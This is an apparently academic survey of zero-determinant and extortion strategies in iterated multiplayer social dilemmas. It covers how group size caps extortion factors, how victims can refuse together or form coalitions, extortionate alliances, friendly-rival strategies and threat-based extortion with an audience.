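The extortioner's payoff is always 2.25 times the average payoff of the other three players, but one of them may still earn more than she does by contributing nothing. If two of the three contribute, the one who doesn't earns 0.93 and the extortioner earns 0.60. In a two-player public goods game, an extortioner never earns less than her opponent.

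### Why larger groups leave fewer choices

Every pC(j) and pD(j) is a probability, so it must lie between 0 and 1. The formula measures changes from 1 if the player has just cooperated and from 0 if she has just defected, so her probability of cooperating can only stay at 1 or fall in the first case, and stay at 0 or rise in the second. She can choose φ small enough to keep the changes within these limits, but she cannot alter their direction. A relation is therefore enforceable exactly when the bracket in the formula is never positive after she cooperates and never negative after she defects.

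In the public goods game, where mutual defection pays nothing, the bracket for an extortioner is positive when her payoff in the round is more than χ times the others' average and negative when it is less. So whenever she defects, her payoff must be at least χ times their average. If it were lower, she would need to contribute even less often to catch up, but her probability of contributing is already zero.

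The rounds in which she contributes cause no trouble, because she then gets no more than the others' average. What matters is how far ahead she gets when she keeps her money. If all the others contribute, she gets rc(n − 1)/n and each of them gets c less. Dividing her payoff by theirs gives the largest factor she can enforce:

χmax = (n − 1)r / ((n − 1)r − n)

If only j of the others contribute, her payoff and the others' average payoff are both proportional to j, so their ratio and the limit it gives do not change.

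The cap applies when r is greater than n/(n − 1). At or below that value, a lone free-rider leaves the contributors with nothing or with a loss, so her payoff exceeds any multiple of theirs that she might want to enforce. With two players, n/(n − 1) is 2 and r is always less than 2, so a two-player extortioner faces no cap. In a group of three the cap applies above r = 1.5, and in a group of ten above about 1.11.

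No strategy, however complicated, lets her enforce a ratio above χmax, because a strategy that enforces a ratio must do so even when the others contribute in every round. In that case, each round gives her either the same payoff as everyone else or the payoff of a lone free-rider, and no mixture of the two can put her further ahead than free-riding every time.

The table below shows the cap for r = 1.6 and c = 1. The last column gives the factor that half-strength tit-for-tat enforces in each group.

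| Group size | Lone free-rider's payoff | Each contributor's payoff | Largest χ | χ of half-strength tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | −0.20 | no cap | 3.50 |
| 3 | 1.07 | 0.07 | 16 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 6 | 2.25 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 0.44 | 3.27 | 1.96 |
| Very large | 1.60 | 0.60 | 2.67 | 1.83 |

In every row the free-rider is ahead by exactly 1, the amount she kept. Her move can never open a gap larger than c between her payoff and the others' average, however much money is in the pot. In a group of 1,000 with r = 100, for instance, a lone free-rider gets 99.9 and each contributor gets 98.9, so the cap is only about 1.01.

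The cap falls as the group grows because one player's defection lowers each other player's payoff by less. With two players and r = 1.6, it lowers the other player's payoff by 0.8, more than the 0.6 he would gain from mutual cooperation. With ten players, it lowers each other player's payoff by 0.16, so each keeps most of that gain.

### At the cap, extortion turns into plain defection

An extortioner who chooses the largest possible factor has to set pD(j) to zero for every j. Once she has kept her money she never contributes again, so in the long run she is an unconditional defector. Unconditional defection enforces a fixed ratio in these groups. In the group of four, a player who always defects gets six times the others' average, whether one, two or all three of them contribute.

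*Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Public Goods Game* (2014), an earlier version of the paper by Pan, Hao and colleagues, includes a numerical example very close to this limit. It plots payoffs for a strategy with χ = 15.8 in a three-player game with r = 1.6, where the cap is 16. Against randomly chosen opponents, the payoffs fell on a straight line, as the theory predicts. The extortioner contributed with a probability of about 0.87 after a round in which she had contributed, but almost never after one in which she had kept her money.

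With r = 1.6, a two-player extortioner can enforce as large a factor as she likes and still return about a quarter of her opponent's cooperation. The extreme she approaches is tit-for-tat at a quarter of its usual strength, which holds her opponent's gain at zero while her own is as high as 0.75. In a group of four, the same quarter-strength rule enforces a factor of 3.5, and to reach the cap of 6 she has to stop responding to the others altogether. So in a group where the cap applies, a player who wants a higher factor has to give up some of the responsiveness that might give the others a reason to contribute.

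Extortion is therefore capped in large groups but still possible. As n grows, the cap approaches r/(r − 1), which is always greater than 1. With r = 1.6, one player among a million can make her gain 2.67 times the average gain of the rest. With r = 1.1, she could enforce a factor of 11, although each full contributor would then gain only about 0.1 for every unit contributed. Pan and colleagues similarly point out that when r is low, the factor can be very large but the others have little reason to contribute.

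They also conclude that enlarging the group or raising r would protect people from "a crafty egoist". Both changes do lower the cap on the ratio. In a group of four, for example, raising r from 1.6 to 3 reduces the cap from 6 to 1.8. But it also raises the lone free-rider's payoff from 1.20 to 2.25, and each contributor's from 0.20 to 1.25. If people care about their absolute payoffs, the falling cap understates how much an extortioner can still gain from a large group.

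A single player cannot avoid the cap, but Hilbe and colleagues show that an alliance of players can raise or remove it in the public goods game.

### Singling out a victim

An extortioner in a group might prefer to target one player and ignore the rest. Govaert and Cao (2019), in *Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs*, analysed a more general kind of ZD strategy that lets us check whether this is possible. Their player can see who cooperated and can tie her payoff to a weighted average of payoffs in which some players count more than others.

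Their conditions rule out extortion of one player alone in a public goods game with three or more players. Suppose an extortioner puts all the weight on one victim, and in some round a third player contributes while she and the victim keep their money. She and the victim then get equal payoffs, so she falls short of her target ratio. To correct this she would have to contribute less often, but she already contributes nothing.

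She can use uneven weights that include everyone, but this lowers the cap on the extortion factor. With three players, r = 1.6 and equal weights, the cap is 16. If she gives one opponent a weight of two-thirds and the other one-third, the limiting round is the one in which only the opponent with the smaller weight contributes. She then gets 0.53 and the others' weighted average payoff is 0.20, so the cap falls to 2.67. Equal weights always allow the highest factor. In this game a player makes or withholds a single contribution that affects everyone, so she cannot reward one opponent without rewarding the others.

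### Fair and generous strategies

Proportional tit-for-tat avoids all of these limits. Its slope is 1, so the baseline drops out of the formula and the bracket becomes the player's own payoff minus the others' average. A defector never gets less than the others' average, and a cooperator never gets more, so the bracket always has the right sign. This is true in every game that meets the three conditions, whatever the group size. Hilbe and colleagues conclude that such fair strategies always exist when the game goes on indefinitely.

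In the public goods game, proportional tit-for-tat has φ = 1/c. The general bound then implies that the player's expected total payoff stays within c of the others' average total, however many rounds are played. A threshold rule is not a ZD strategy, because its probability of cooperating jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point instead of rising in equal steps.

In the public goods game, generous strategies, which take full cooperation as their baseline, face the same restriction on the slope as extortionate ones. This limits how far a generous player's payoff can fall below the full-cooperation payoff relative to the others' payoffs. In the group of four, her shortfall can be at most six times their average shortfall. The limiting case is a player who always contributes, whereas for extortion it is a player who never does.

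### Fixing what the others earn

Group size more severely restricts equalizers, the ZD strategies that hold the other players' average payoff at a chosen value. In large groups, a single player cannot fix that average at any value.

To keep the average at a level l, a player must be able to push it up to l when the others contribute nothing, and down to l when they all contribute. Her own contribution raises each of their payoffs from zero to rc/n in the first case, so l can be at most rc/n. In the second case, they still get rc(n − 1)/n − c each if she withholds her contribution, so l must be at least that much. Both conditions can hold only if

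r ≤ n/(n − 2), or equivalently n ≤ 2r/(r − 1).

With r = 1.6 and c = 1, a player in a two-person game can hold the other's payoff at any value from 0 to 0.6. In larger groups she can hold the others' average payoff, but the range narrows to 0.07 to 0.53 in a group of three, 0.20 to 0.40 in a group of four, and 0.28 to 0.32 in a group of five. In a group of six or more she cannot enforce any value. At r = 3 she can do so only in groups of up to three, and in a group of three she can hold the others' average only at exactly 1.

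Extortion survives in larger groups but equalizers disappear, because equalizing is harder. An extortioner can let the others' average payoff change as long as her own changes with it. An equalizer has to keep that average fixed, so she must cancel every change in the others' behaviour with her single contribution, whose effect on each of them shrinks as the group grows. Pan and colleagues show that a player cannot fix her own payoff in the public goods game either, as Press and Dyson had found for two players.

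### When one volunteer is enough

How quickly the cap falls depends on the game. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone receives a benefit b if at least one player volunteers, and each volunteer gives up a smaller amount c. If nobody volunteers, everyone gets nothing. Bystanders deciding whether to call an ambulance are in roughly this position, since one call is enough.

With two players, an extortioner does best when the other player volunteers every time. She gets b and he gets b − c, so the largest extortion factor is b/(b − c), which is 3 for b = 1.5 and c = 1. The factor is capped even with two players because the other player always gets a positive payoff by volunteering.

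In a larger group, the round that limits the extortioner is the one in which exactly one other player volunteers. She gets b, but so do the n − 2 others who stood by, and the volunteer's cost is spread over the average of n − 1 players. The general condition of Hilbe and colleagues then gives

χmax = b(n − 1) / (b(n − 1) − c).

For b = 1.5 and c = 1, the cap falls from 3 with two players to 1.5 with three, 1.29 with four and 1.08 with ten, and it tends to 1 as the group grows. In this game, unlike in the public goods game, extortion by a single player therefore fades away in very large groups. Even an alliance of everyone but one player can only raise the cap back to b/(b − c), the two-player value.

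Govaert and Cao used their own conditions to derive the same limit on extortion in the snowdrift game, where cooperators share the cost of clearing a road that everyone then uses. If only one of the other players clears the road, that player bears the whole cost and the round is identical to one in the volunteer's dilemma. With a generous strategy, however, a single player can enforce any slope between 0 and 1 in the snowdrift game at every group size.

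How much a single player can impose depends on the game as well as the size of the group. In the public goods game, an extortioner can free-ride on everyone at once, and each contributor earns c less than she does. In the volunteer's dilemma, one volunteer is enough, so most of the others may also be free-riding and earning as much as she does.

### Groups whose game may end

Govaert and Cao also studied what a player can enforce in a group when each round is followed by another only with probability w. As with two players, an extortioner must defect in the first round, and a generous player must cooperate. In the public goods game, both can still enforce any slope allowed in the infinite game if w is high enough, so the possibility that the game ends does not lower χmax.

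For an extortioner with slope s, the minimum is

w ≥ [1 − (1 − s)(r − r/n)] / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − r/n)].

In the group of four with r = 1.6, this simplifies to w ≥ (6 − χ)/(2χ + 3). A factor of 2.25 requires w to be at least 1/2, or an average of at least two rounds. A factor of 1.1 requires an average of about 17 rounds. At the cap of 6, the minimum w is zero because an unconditional defector can carry out her strategy in a single round.

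Group size limits which extortion factors a player can enforce, but a factor that remains available does not need a longer game in a larger group. For χ = 2.25 and r = 1.6, the minimum average length is about 2.7 rounds with two players, 2 with four and 1.6 with ten. A given extortion factor is closer to the cap in a larger group, so the extortioner has to do less to reward the others.

As with two players, no strategy is exactly fair when the game may end. A proportional tit-for-tat player who opens by keeping her money free-rides for one round and never fully makes up for it. In the group of four with w = 1/2, she enforces the same ratio of 2.25 as the half-strength player does in the infinite game. If the others always contribute, she free-rides in the first round and contributes in every later round, and the expected payoffs per round are again 0.90 for her and 0.40 for each of them.

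The difference soon becomes negligible as games get longer. In games averaging 100 rounds, a proportional tit-for-tat player who opens with defection enforces a ratio of about 1.017. If she opens with cooperation, she is slightly generous.

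## Theory of the victims' side: free-riding, refusal and coalitions

An extortioner in a group ties her payoff to the average of her victims' payoffs, but her rule doesn't determine how the payoffs are divided among them. A victim who stops contributing keeps all of what he would have contributed, while the extortioner's response hurts all the victims equally, whereas in a two-player game the only victim bears the whole response.

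### A dilemma among the victims

In a public goods game with r = 1.6 and c = 1, an extortioner with slope 1/2 gains twice as much as the other players do on average. Each victim in this example either contributes in every round or never does. A lone victim gets 0.33 by contributing and 0 by refusing, so he does better to contribute, and the extortioner then gets 0.67.

In a group of four, the extortioner has three victims. The table gives the long-run payoffs of the extortioner and one victim, depending on what that victim and the other two do.

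| Other victims who contribute | His payoff if he contributes | His payoff if he does not | Her payoff if he contributes | Her payoff if he does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.52 | 0 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.05 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.57 |

If all three victims comply, each gets 0.43 and the extortioner gets 0.86. But any one of them could stop complying and get 0.95. Stopping gains a victim 0.52 whatever the other two do.

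Extortion in a larger group differs from extortion in a pair because each victim gets back less of what he contributes. Payoffs in the public goods game depend only on how often each player contributes, so the extortioner's rule fixes her long-run rate of contributing as a multiple of her victims' combined rate. With one victim, she returns two contributions for every three of his. His contribution costs 1 and brings him 0.80 directly and another 0.53 through her. With three victims, she returns about one contribution for every five of theirs. A victim's contribution then brings him 0.40 directly and 0.08 through her, a total of less than half its cost.

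The same contribution also brings 0.48 to each of the other two victims, so the three together get back 1.43. The victims are therefore playing their own public goods game, with three players and a multiplication factor of 1.43, which is a social dilemma like the original game.

A fairer player would not remove this dilemma. If the fourth player uses proportional tit-for-tat, she contributes once for every three contributions the others make, and the others face a three-player game with a factor of 1.6. In general, one such player turns an n-player public goods game into an (n − 1)-player game with the same r. When n is 2, only one player is left, and he has no dilemma because he gets back r, which is more than 1, for each unit he contributes. When m players use proportional tit-for-tat, each of the remaining n − m gains by contributing only if r is greater than n − m. With r = 1.6, all but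 one of the players must therefore use proportional tit-for-tat before the last one gains by contributing.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated a player who keeps to one ZD strategy while the others try alternatives and tend to keep those with higher payoffs. With r = 2, the fixed player's payoff fell as the group grew, whichever strategy she used. In small groups, a fixed extortioner or proportional tit-for-tat player led the others towards cooperative strategies, and proportional tit-for-tat gave the fixed player a higher payoff than extortion did. In groups of eight, the others mostly defected if she always contributed, but her choice among the remaining strategies made little difference to the mix they ended up with. All the players could choose from only five ZD strategies, so the group size at which her influence vanished may be different for other learners.

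### What one player can deter

Reacting more sharply to each victim can help an extortioner only so much, because in each round she has only one contribution to give or withhold, and it is worth r/n to any one victim. A victim who stops contributing saves 1 − r/n per round, since r/n of his contribution would have come back to him. Even if she contributed in every round while he did and never again once he stopped, he would lose by stopping only if r/n exceeded 1 − r/n, that is, if r/n exceeded 1/2.

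This condition always holds in pairs, since r is more than 1. In a group of four, r must be above 2, and in a group of a hundred, it must be above 50. The argument assumes the other victims do not react to what he does. If they also withdraw when he stops, they add to the deterrent.

ZD strategies need an even higher r, because they react in equal steps to each additional contributor. A player who uses a fair or extortionate ZD strategy returns at most 1/(n − 1) of a contribution for each contribution she receives, so a victim gets back at most r/(n − 1) times what he puts in. Each victim therefore has his own reason to contribute only if r is greater than n − 1. In a group of three with r = 2.5, for example, each victim gains by complying as long as the extortion factor is below 1.6, although the extortioner could enforce factors up to 2.5. In a group of four, this is possible only if r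 is above 3.

Raising r therefore lowers the cap on χ, which is why Pan and colleagues recommend it as a protection against extortion, but it also makes each victim more willing to give in.

### Strategies that enforce cooperation

A player who wants full cooperation rather than a larger share can use the same threat. Li and Hao (2019), in *Cooperation Enforcement and Collusion Resistance in Repeated Public Goods Games*, call a memory-one strategy cooperation-enforcing if its user contributes in the first round, contributes again after any round in which everyone contributed, and ensures that either every player's long-run payoff equals the full-cooperation payoff or each of her opponents gets strictly less than that. Such a strategy limits what each opponent can earn, while a ZD strategy controls only an average of their payoffs.

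Li and Hao proved that these strategies exist only if r/n is greater than 1/2, and that above this threshold a player can construct one. The main requirement is that she must not forgive too quickly. Let q be the probability that she stops contributing after a round in which exactly one opponent held out, and let p be the probability that she starts again while he is still holding out. In each round she contributes, he gains 1 − r/n compared with full cooperation. In each round she withholds, he loses 2r/n − 1. He comes out behind only if

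p < q × (2r/n − 1)/(1 − r/n).

In a group of four with r = 2.2, a player who always stops contributing after a single defection (q = 1) must resume with a probability below 0.22. As r falls towards n/2, this limit falls to zero, at which point she can never forgive a holdout. Her strategy then resembles grim trigger, which contributes until someone defects and then never again. Li and Hao's theorem sets similar limits for rounds in which other numbers of players contributed. The theorem assumes that the game never ends and that everyone sees every move correctly.

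Win-stay lose-shift also satisfies the theorem in groups of three or more when r is above n/2. Its group version contributes only after rounds in which all players made the same choice. Li and Hao tested it against 100,000 randomly drawn pairs of memory-one opponents in a three-player game with r = 2. No opponent got more than 1, the payoff each player receives under full cooperation.

Opponents do not necessarily reach the limit on what each can earn. If one opponent in the same three-player game always defects, the other gets −1/3 by contributing, because the win-stay lose-shift player never joins him in contributing, and 1/3 by defecting, because that player then contributes in every second round. So full cooperation is best for each opponent only when the other cooperates too. In Li and Hao's simulations, two opponents that learned independently did not reach full cooperation.

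Enforcement is much easier when everyone takes part. According to Hilbe and colleagues, a group in which all players use win-stay lose-shift is in equilibrium when r is at least 2n/(n + 1), which is below 2 for any group size. A player who defects once against such a group earns r(n − 1)/n in that round, and then nobody contributes for a round before cooperation resumes. Cooperating in both rounds would have earned the player 2(r − 1). In a group of ten, this joint punishment sustains cooperation from r = 1.82, while a lone enforcer needs r to be above 5.

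Li and Hao also proved that cooperation-enforcing strategies resist collusion. Suppose m players agree on how many of them will contribute, while everyone else contributes in every round. When one colluder withholds a contribution, it saves that player 1 but lowers each colluder's payoff by r/n, or mr/n in total. Since m is at least 2 and r is above n/2, the loss is greater than the saving, so the colluders' average payoff is highest when they all contribute.

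The argument assumes that outsiders keep contributing, although an enforcer would stop. This is the most favourable case for the colluders, so if they cannot gain here, they cannot gain however the outsiders behave. This part of the argument therefore does not depend on the enforcing strategy. When r is above n/2, no group of two or more can gain by withholding together, so players need to deter only lone defectors. Below that threshold, small groups can gain from collusion. In the group of four with r = 1.6, two players who withhold while the other two contribute get 0.80 each, compared with 0.60 under full cooperation. If three withhold, they get only 0.40 each.

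### Victims who agree to comply

Binding agreements resolve the dilemma among the victims but do not free them from the extortioner. Hilbe and colleagues point out that if her strategy is fixed, the victims do best as a group by contributing in every round. In the group of four, an agreement to contribute raises each victim's payoff from 0 to 0.43 and the extortioner's from 0 to 0.86, so she would have reason to help them organise.

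The agreement needs enforcement because each victim could still get 0.95 by breaking it. One possibility is a contract that changes the payoffs before the game starts. *Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) proves that such contracts can make joint cooperation in an n-player prisoner's dilemma a strong Nash equilibrium, meaning that no coalition of any size can improve the outcome for its members by changing strategy together.

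 An agreement that binds only the victims to contribute would still leave the extortioner with her double share.

### Victims who refuse together

If the extortioner can change her strategy, the victims can use their agreement to put pressure on her. Suppose all three play proportional tit-for-tat, which makes each one's payoff equal the average of the other players' payoffs. Then each victim earns the group average, and so must she. But her rule requires her to gain twice as much as they do. Both conditions can hold only if everyone gets zero, the mutual-defection payoff.

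This pressure depends on nearly all the victims joining in. The next table shows long-run payoffs in the same group when some victims insist on equal shares and the rest contribute in every round.

| Victims who insist on equal shares | Extortioner | Each insisting victim | Each victim who always contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.86 | – | 0.43 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
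| 3 | 0 | 0 | – |

When only one of several victims insists on equal shares, the extortioner loses just 0.04 and each of the other victims loses 0.07. When the last victim joins the others in insisting, the extortioner loses 0.71 and that victim gives up 0.18. In a two-player game, the only victim has all of this leverage, because his refusal alone takes the extortioner from 0.67 to 0.

Insisting on exactly equal shares is also a poor way for victims to teach an extortioner who learns in small steps. Against three victims who do this, she gets zero at any extortion factor above 1, so lowering it from 2 to 1.5 gains her nothing. Even if she becomes perfectly fair, the group is then four proportional tit-for-tat players, who will go on defecting if they are all defecting already. The exact standoff also requires an endless game, because no strategy is exactly fair in a game that may end.

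Slightly generous victims avoid the first two problems. Hilbe and colleagues derived a formula for the payoffs in a group where everyone uses a ZD strategy. If all three victims use a generous strategy with a slope of 0.9 and a baseline of 0.60, the full-cooperation payoff, then by this formula the extortioner gets 0.28 with a factor of 2, 0.41 with a factor of 1.25, and 0.60 with a factor of 1. Each step towards fairness raises her payoff, much as it does against an unbending opponent in a two-player game.

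While the extortioner holds out at a factor of 2, each of the three victims gets 0.14. If one victim gives in and contributes in every round, his payoff rises to 0.20, the other two victims' payoffs rise to 0.44, and the extortioner's rises to 0.72. Each victim would therefore like someone to give in, but would prefer it to be one of the others. Naive learners are likely to give in, as they do in two-player games.

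### Alliances of extortioners

Extortioners can form alliances too. Hilbe and colleagues analysed k allies who all use the same ZD strategy with slope s, and found that together they hold the outsiders to a smaller fraction of their own gain than any of them would alone. Each ally holds the other players' average gain to s times her own. That average includes her fellow allies, who gain as much as she does, so the outsiders must gain less to bring it down. If two allies in a group of four use s = 1/2 and gain 1 each, each ally's three co-players must average 0.5. One of the three is the other ally, who gains 1, so the two outsiders can gain only 0.25 each on average.

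In general, the outsiders' average gain is the allies' average gain multiplied by the effective slope:

effective slope = (s(n − 1) − (k − 1)) / (n − k)

Allies who want to enforce a relation of this kind must agree on s, although their baselines may differ. *Towards an Iterated Game Model with Multiple Adversaries in Smart-World Systems* derives joint control differently, by extending Press and Dyson's determinant to columns that several players' strategies determine together. In its model, the colluding players can also try to fix their opponents' payoffs at a chosen value.

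Alliances can raise the cap on the extortion factor and eventually remove it. In the public goods game, the cap disappears once

k/n ≥ (r − 1)/r.

When r = 1.6, an alliance of at least 37.5% of the group can leave the outsiders with nothing by withholding together, even if every outsider contributes. In a group of 100, a lone extortioner can enforce an extortion factor of at most 2.71. Twenty allies can reach 4.57, thirty can reach 9.33, and thirty-eight have no upper limit.

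A higher ratio does not always bring a higher payoff. If the outsiders all contribute, an ally who withholds saves 1 but lowers the allies' combined return by kr/n, so the alliance gains from withholding only when k is less than n/r. When r is above 2, an alliance large enough for unlimited extortion has more than n/r members, and they would earn more under full cooperation. Simulations by Hilbe and colleagues fit this pattern. In groups of seven with r = 3, where the outsiders used random memory-one strategies, extortionate alliances had the largest advantage over outsiders, but sufficiently large generous alliances earned the most. Extortionate allies also hurt each other when they retaliate against defections.

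An alliance also doesn't remove the dilemma among its victims as long as there are at least two of them. With two allies at s = 1/2 in the group of four, each outsider gets 0.18 if both contribute, but if one of them stops contributing, that outsider gets 0.59.

When n − 1 players form the alliance, the one remaining victim no longer shares their response with anyone. His incentive then depends on the sign of the effective slope, s(n − 1) − (n − 2). If three allies in the group of four use s = 0.8, the slope is 0.4. The victim gets 0.21 by contributing in every round and 0 by never contributing, so he complies. If they use s = 1/2, the slope is −0.5 and he gets −0.23 by contributing. Any gain for the allies is then a loss for him, so he has a reason to harm them. He harms them most by withholding his contributions, which leaves everyone at zero.

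The same calculation shows that when everyone in a group extorts everyone else, all gains are zero. If one player then starts to learn, that player has a reason to cooperate only if the slope is above (n − 2)/(n − 1), or equivalently if the extortion factor χ is below (n − 1)/(n − 2).

| Group size | Mutual extortion leaves a learner reason to cooperate if χ is below |
|---|---|
| 2 | no limit |
| 3 | 2 |
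| 4 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.125 |
| 100 | 1.01 |

Above these values, mutual extortion is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody contributes. Mutual extortion is never an equilibrium between two players, so the agents that Weis and colleagues trained in pairs could move from it to cooperation by following their own incentives. Agents in a large group have the same incentive only if the extortion is almost fair.

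The same threshold applies to generous strategies. A group whose members all use a generous strategy resists a lone defector only if the strategy's slope is at least (n − 2)/(n − 1). With a slope of 0.8, defectors gain an advantage once the group has more than six members. In simulations with r = 2, Hilbe and colleagues found that generous strategies were the most common in groups of fewer than six, while defection and extortion prevailed in larger ones.

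### Strategies that cooperate and cannot be outdone

A free-rider can still earn more than a proportional tit-for-tat player. In *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game*, Murase and Baek (2021) constructed a strategy that prevents this. They call it a friendly rival because players cooperate almost all the time when everyone uses it, despite occasional mistakes, and because no opponent can earn more than its user in the long run.

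The strategy works by counting defections. In a public goods game, two players who have defected equally often have earned the same total, whatever the order of their moves. The user follows five rules:

- If everyone contributed in the last round, contribute.
- If full cooperation has broken down recently and nobody has defected more often than she has since then, contribute and accept any punishment.
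- If someone has defected more often than she has since then, defect.
- If she can remember no round of full cooperation, but all players except one contributed in the last round, contribute.
- In all other cases, defect.

The first three rules apply only while the players' defection counts within her memory differ by less than n. If one player defects by mistake, the others each defect once while he contributes. This evens the counts, and everyone cooperates again.

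A group of friendly rivals is in equilibrium for any r above 1. A player who switches to another strategy cannot earn more than any other player, and the group cannot earn more than it does under full cooperation, so the player who switches cannot earn more than the full-cooperation payoff. This is consistent with the r/n condition because everyone else stops cooperating when one player defects.

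A friendly rival makes sure that an extortioner never earns more than he does. If all her victims are friendly rivals, her rule requires her to gain more than their average, but their strategies keep her from gaining more than any of them. Everyone therefore gets zero, as in a joint refusal. A lone friendly rival protects only himself. When Murase and Baek put one in groups of three and four with randomly drawn memory-one players, he behaved much like a player who always defects.

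The strategy also needs a longer memory in larger groups. With n players, it uses the last 2n − 1 rounds. Any friendly rival needs at least n, because a player with a shorter memory cannot always tell whether an opponent is correcting someone's mistake or attacking. Murase and Baek found that, with a mistake rate of 1 in 10,000, groups of two, three and four cooperated 99.9%, 99.7% and 97.8% of the time.

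Recovering from a long deadlock is harder in a group of four than in a pair. In a pair, an extortioner who reforms can restart cooperation by contributing twice in a row, since her first contribution leads her opponent to contribute again. In a group of four, three players must contribute in the same round before the recovery rule applies, so two of her former victims would have to contribute by mistake in the same round as she does.

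Hilbe (2017) started from general properties that a robust cooperative strategy should have in social dilemmas of any size. One strategy with these properties is the all-or-none rule, under which a player contributes only if, in each of the last k rounds, all players made the same choice. Players using this rule return to cooperation after k rounds of mutual defection, so a reformed extortioner would not have to wait for mistakes. But a player who always defects can exploit them each time they return. A group of victims therefore has to choose between a rule that lets cooperation resume easily and one that no opponent can beat.

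A friendly rival in a group of ten must remember at least ten rounds, and evolution may not produce memories that long. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *Small games and long memories promote cooperation*, simulated populations of ten in which both strategies and memory length could change. When the players met in pairs, longer memories evolved quickly and cooperation replaced defection, but when all ten played together, memory reached only two rounds after 50,000 generations and defection remained more common than cooperation.

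## Models in which the extortioner can treat each opponent separately

More victims can make extortion easier if the extortioner can respond to each of them separately. In a public goods game, she chooses whether to contribute in each round, and her choice affects everyone equally. A landlord with many tenants, by contrast, can evict one and leave the rest alone. If an extortioner chooses a separate move towards each opponent, and the opponents do not affect each other's payoffs, the game with n victims amounts to n separate two-player games.

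The table compares the two cases for three victims, with r = 1.6, c = 1 and an extortioner who uses a slope of 1/2. In the last column, she plays a separate two-player public goods game with each victim.

| | One game for all four players | Three separate games |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner's payoff if all comply | 0.86 | 2.00 |
| Each victim's payoff if all comply | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Payoff of a victim who alone refuses | 0.95 | 0 |
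| Effect of his refusal on each other victim | −0.48 | 0 |
| Largest extortion factor | 6 | no cap |

The extortioner earns more in the separate games partly because she can make three contributions a round instead of one. The victims' incentives also change, because a victim who refuses in a separate game loses everything he had gained. Each victim therefore has the same reason to comply as a lone victim would, however many others there are. The extortioner can also choose a different extortion factor for each victim.

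A victim's refusal also puts less pressure on the extortioner as the number of victims grows. It takes away a third of her gains if there are three victims, but only a twentieth if there are twenty. She also has more to lose by giving in to one victim, because if the others find out, they have reason to refuse too.

The victims could still leave her with nothing by all refusing, but each of them would gain by breaking this agreement and complying.

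### Several games at once

An extortioner playing several separate games could also link them, for example by punishing a defection in one game with her move in another. Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, examined what such links add. As in a single game, a player who wants some combination of payoffs to average zero needs one action that never lets it fall below zero and another that never lets it rise above zero. When several games run in parallel, their worst cases add up, so a player who cannot control the combination in any single game cannot control its total by linking the games.

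A player who cannot fix her opponent's payoff in one game can sometimes fix the opponent's total payoff if they also play another. In the usual prisoner's dilemma, she can hold her opponent's payoff at any value from 1 to 3. In matching pennies, where one player wins 1 and the other loses 1, she cannot fix it. If they play both games, she can hold the opponent's total at 2. Equal payoffs are harder to guarantee. In symmetric two-player games, she can enforce equal payoffs overall only if she can enforce them in every game.

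An extortioner facing a different victim in each game does not need links between the games. Her advantage comes from responding to each victim individually, and she loses it if she must use the same move against all of them.

In *Nothing Wasted*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) proposed an extortion scheme for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. A device defects by training on only part of its data, and the server defects by withholding the finished model. Hu and colleagues considered applying a two-player strategy to each device but rejected this as inefficient. Under their "collective extortion" strategy, the server either returns the model to every device or withholds it from all.

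The strategy compares each player's payoff with what that player would get under full cooperation, and keeps the server's difference equal to χ times the sum of the devices' differences. Because the baseline is full cooperation and χ is at least 1, the strategy is closer to a generous one than to extortion. In simulations with eight devices, cooperation rose to 100% from every starting level. This took about 10 rounds with χ = 1 and 50 with χ = 4, and the final payoffs were the same for both values.

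The proof that each device gains by cooperating is less convincing, because it assumes that one defecting device lowers the server's payoff as much as if all the devices had defected. By Hu and colleagues' formula and numbers, the server's profit from the model falls from 9.910 to 9.907 when one of the eight devices defects, and to about 5 when all of them do. A single device therefore has almost no effect on the server's payoff, and withholding the model would punish the other seven equally. This is the free-riding problem of the public goods game again. The server could avoid it by withholding the model only from devices that defected. It would need no extra information to do this, since the collective strategy already depends on every device's last move.

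### Making an example of one victim

Threats can give an extortioner a further advantage, because punishing one victim may persuade others to give in. Stuart Armstrong makes this argument in *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*. His extortioner demands something and threatens to hurt anyone who refuses, even if doing so also hurts her. A ZD extortioner can only withhold cooperation, and the theory takes her strategy as fixed, but Armstrong's extortioner has to convince people that she will carry out her threat.

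An extortioner gains nothing by punishing a lone victim who is known never to give in. If she has twenty victims, though, punishing one who refuses shows the other nineteen that she carries out her threats. If each punishment costs her as much as ten payments, it is worthwhile when it keeps at least eleven other victims paying who would otherwise have stopped. Armstrong adds that she may even want one victim to resist, so that she can make an example of him.

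The advantage shifts to the victim when many extortioners face one victim. A government dealing with many potential hostage-takers has reason to refuse even if refusing causes great harm, since paying one would encourage the rest. The extortioners have no other victims to intimidate. When there are many extortioners and many victims, Armstrong expects several stable outcomes and no clear advantage for either side.

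Armstrong distinguishes extortion from brinkmanship, the threat to wreck a deal that both sides want. A reputation for wrecking deals puts off future partners, so an audience makes brinkmanship less effective. Some commenters found the distinction unclear, and one gave the example of Walmart demanding very low prices from its suppliers. The reply was that this is closer to extortion if a supplier has no other buyer. By this test, a ZD extortioner resembles a brinkman who has trapped her partners, because the rules of the repeated game do not let her victims leave. If they could choose other partners, a reputation for unequal terms would count against her.

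A related post, *Blackmail, continued*, considers whether a victim can protect himself by announcing that he will never pay. Its example is American prosecutors who threaten defendants with long lists of charges to make them accept plea bargains. When a defendant refuses, prosecutors must sometimes go to trial and seek a very harsh sentence to keep the threat credible. A defendant who publicly commits to refusing may therefore be the one they single out for this treatment. The threat would be useless if everyone made the same commitment, but if only a few do and many others give in, prosecutors still benefit from punishing those few.

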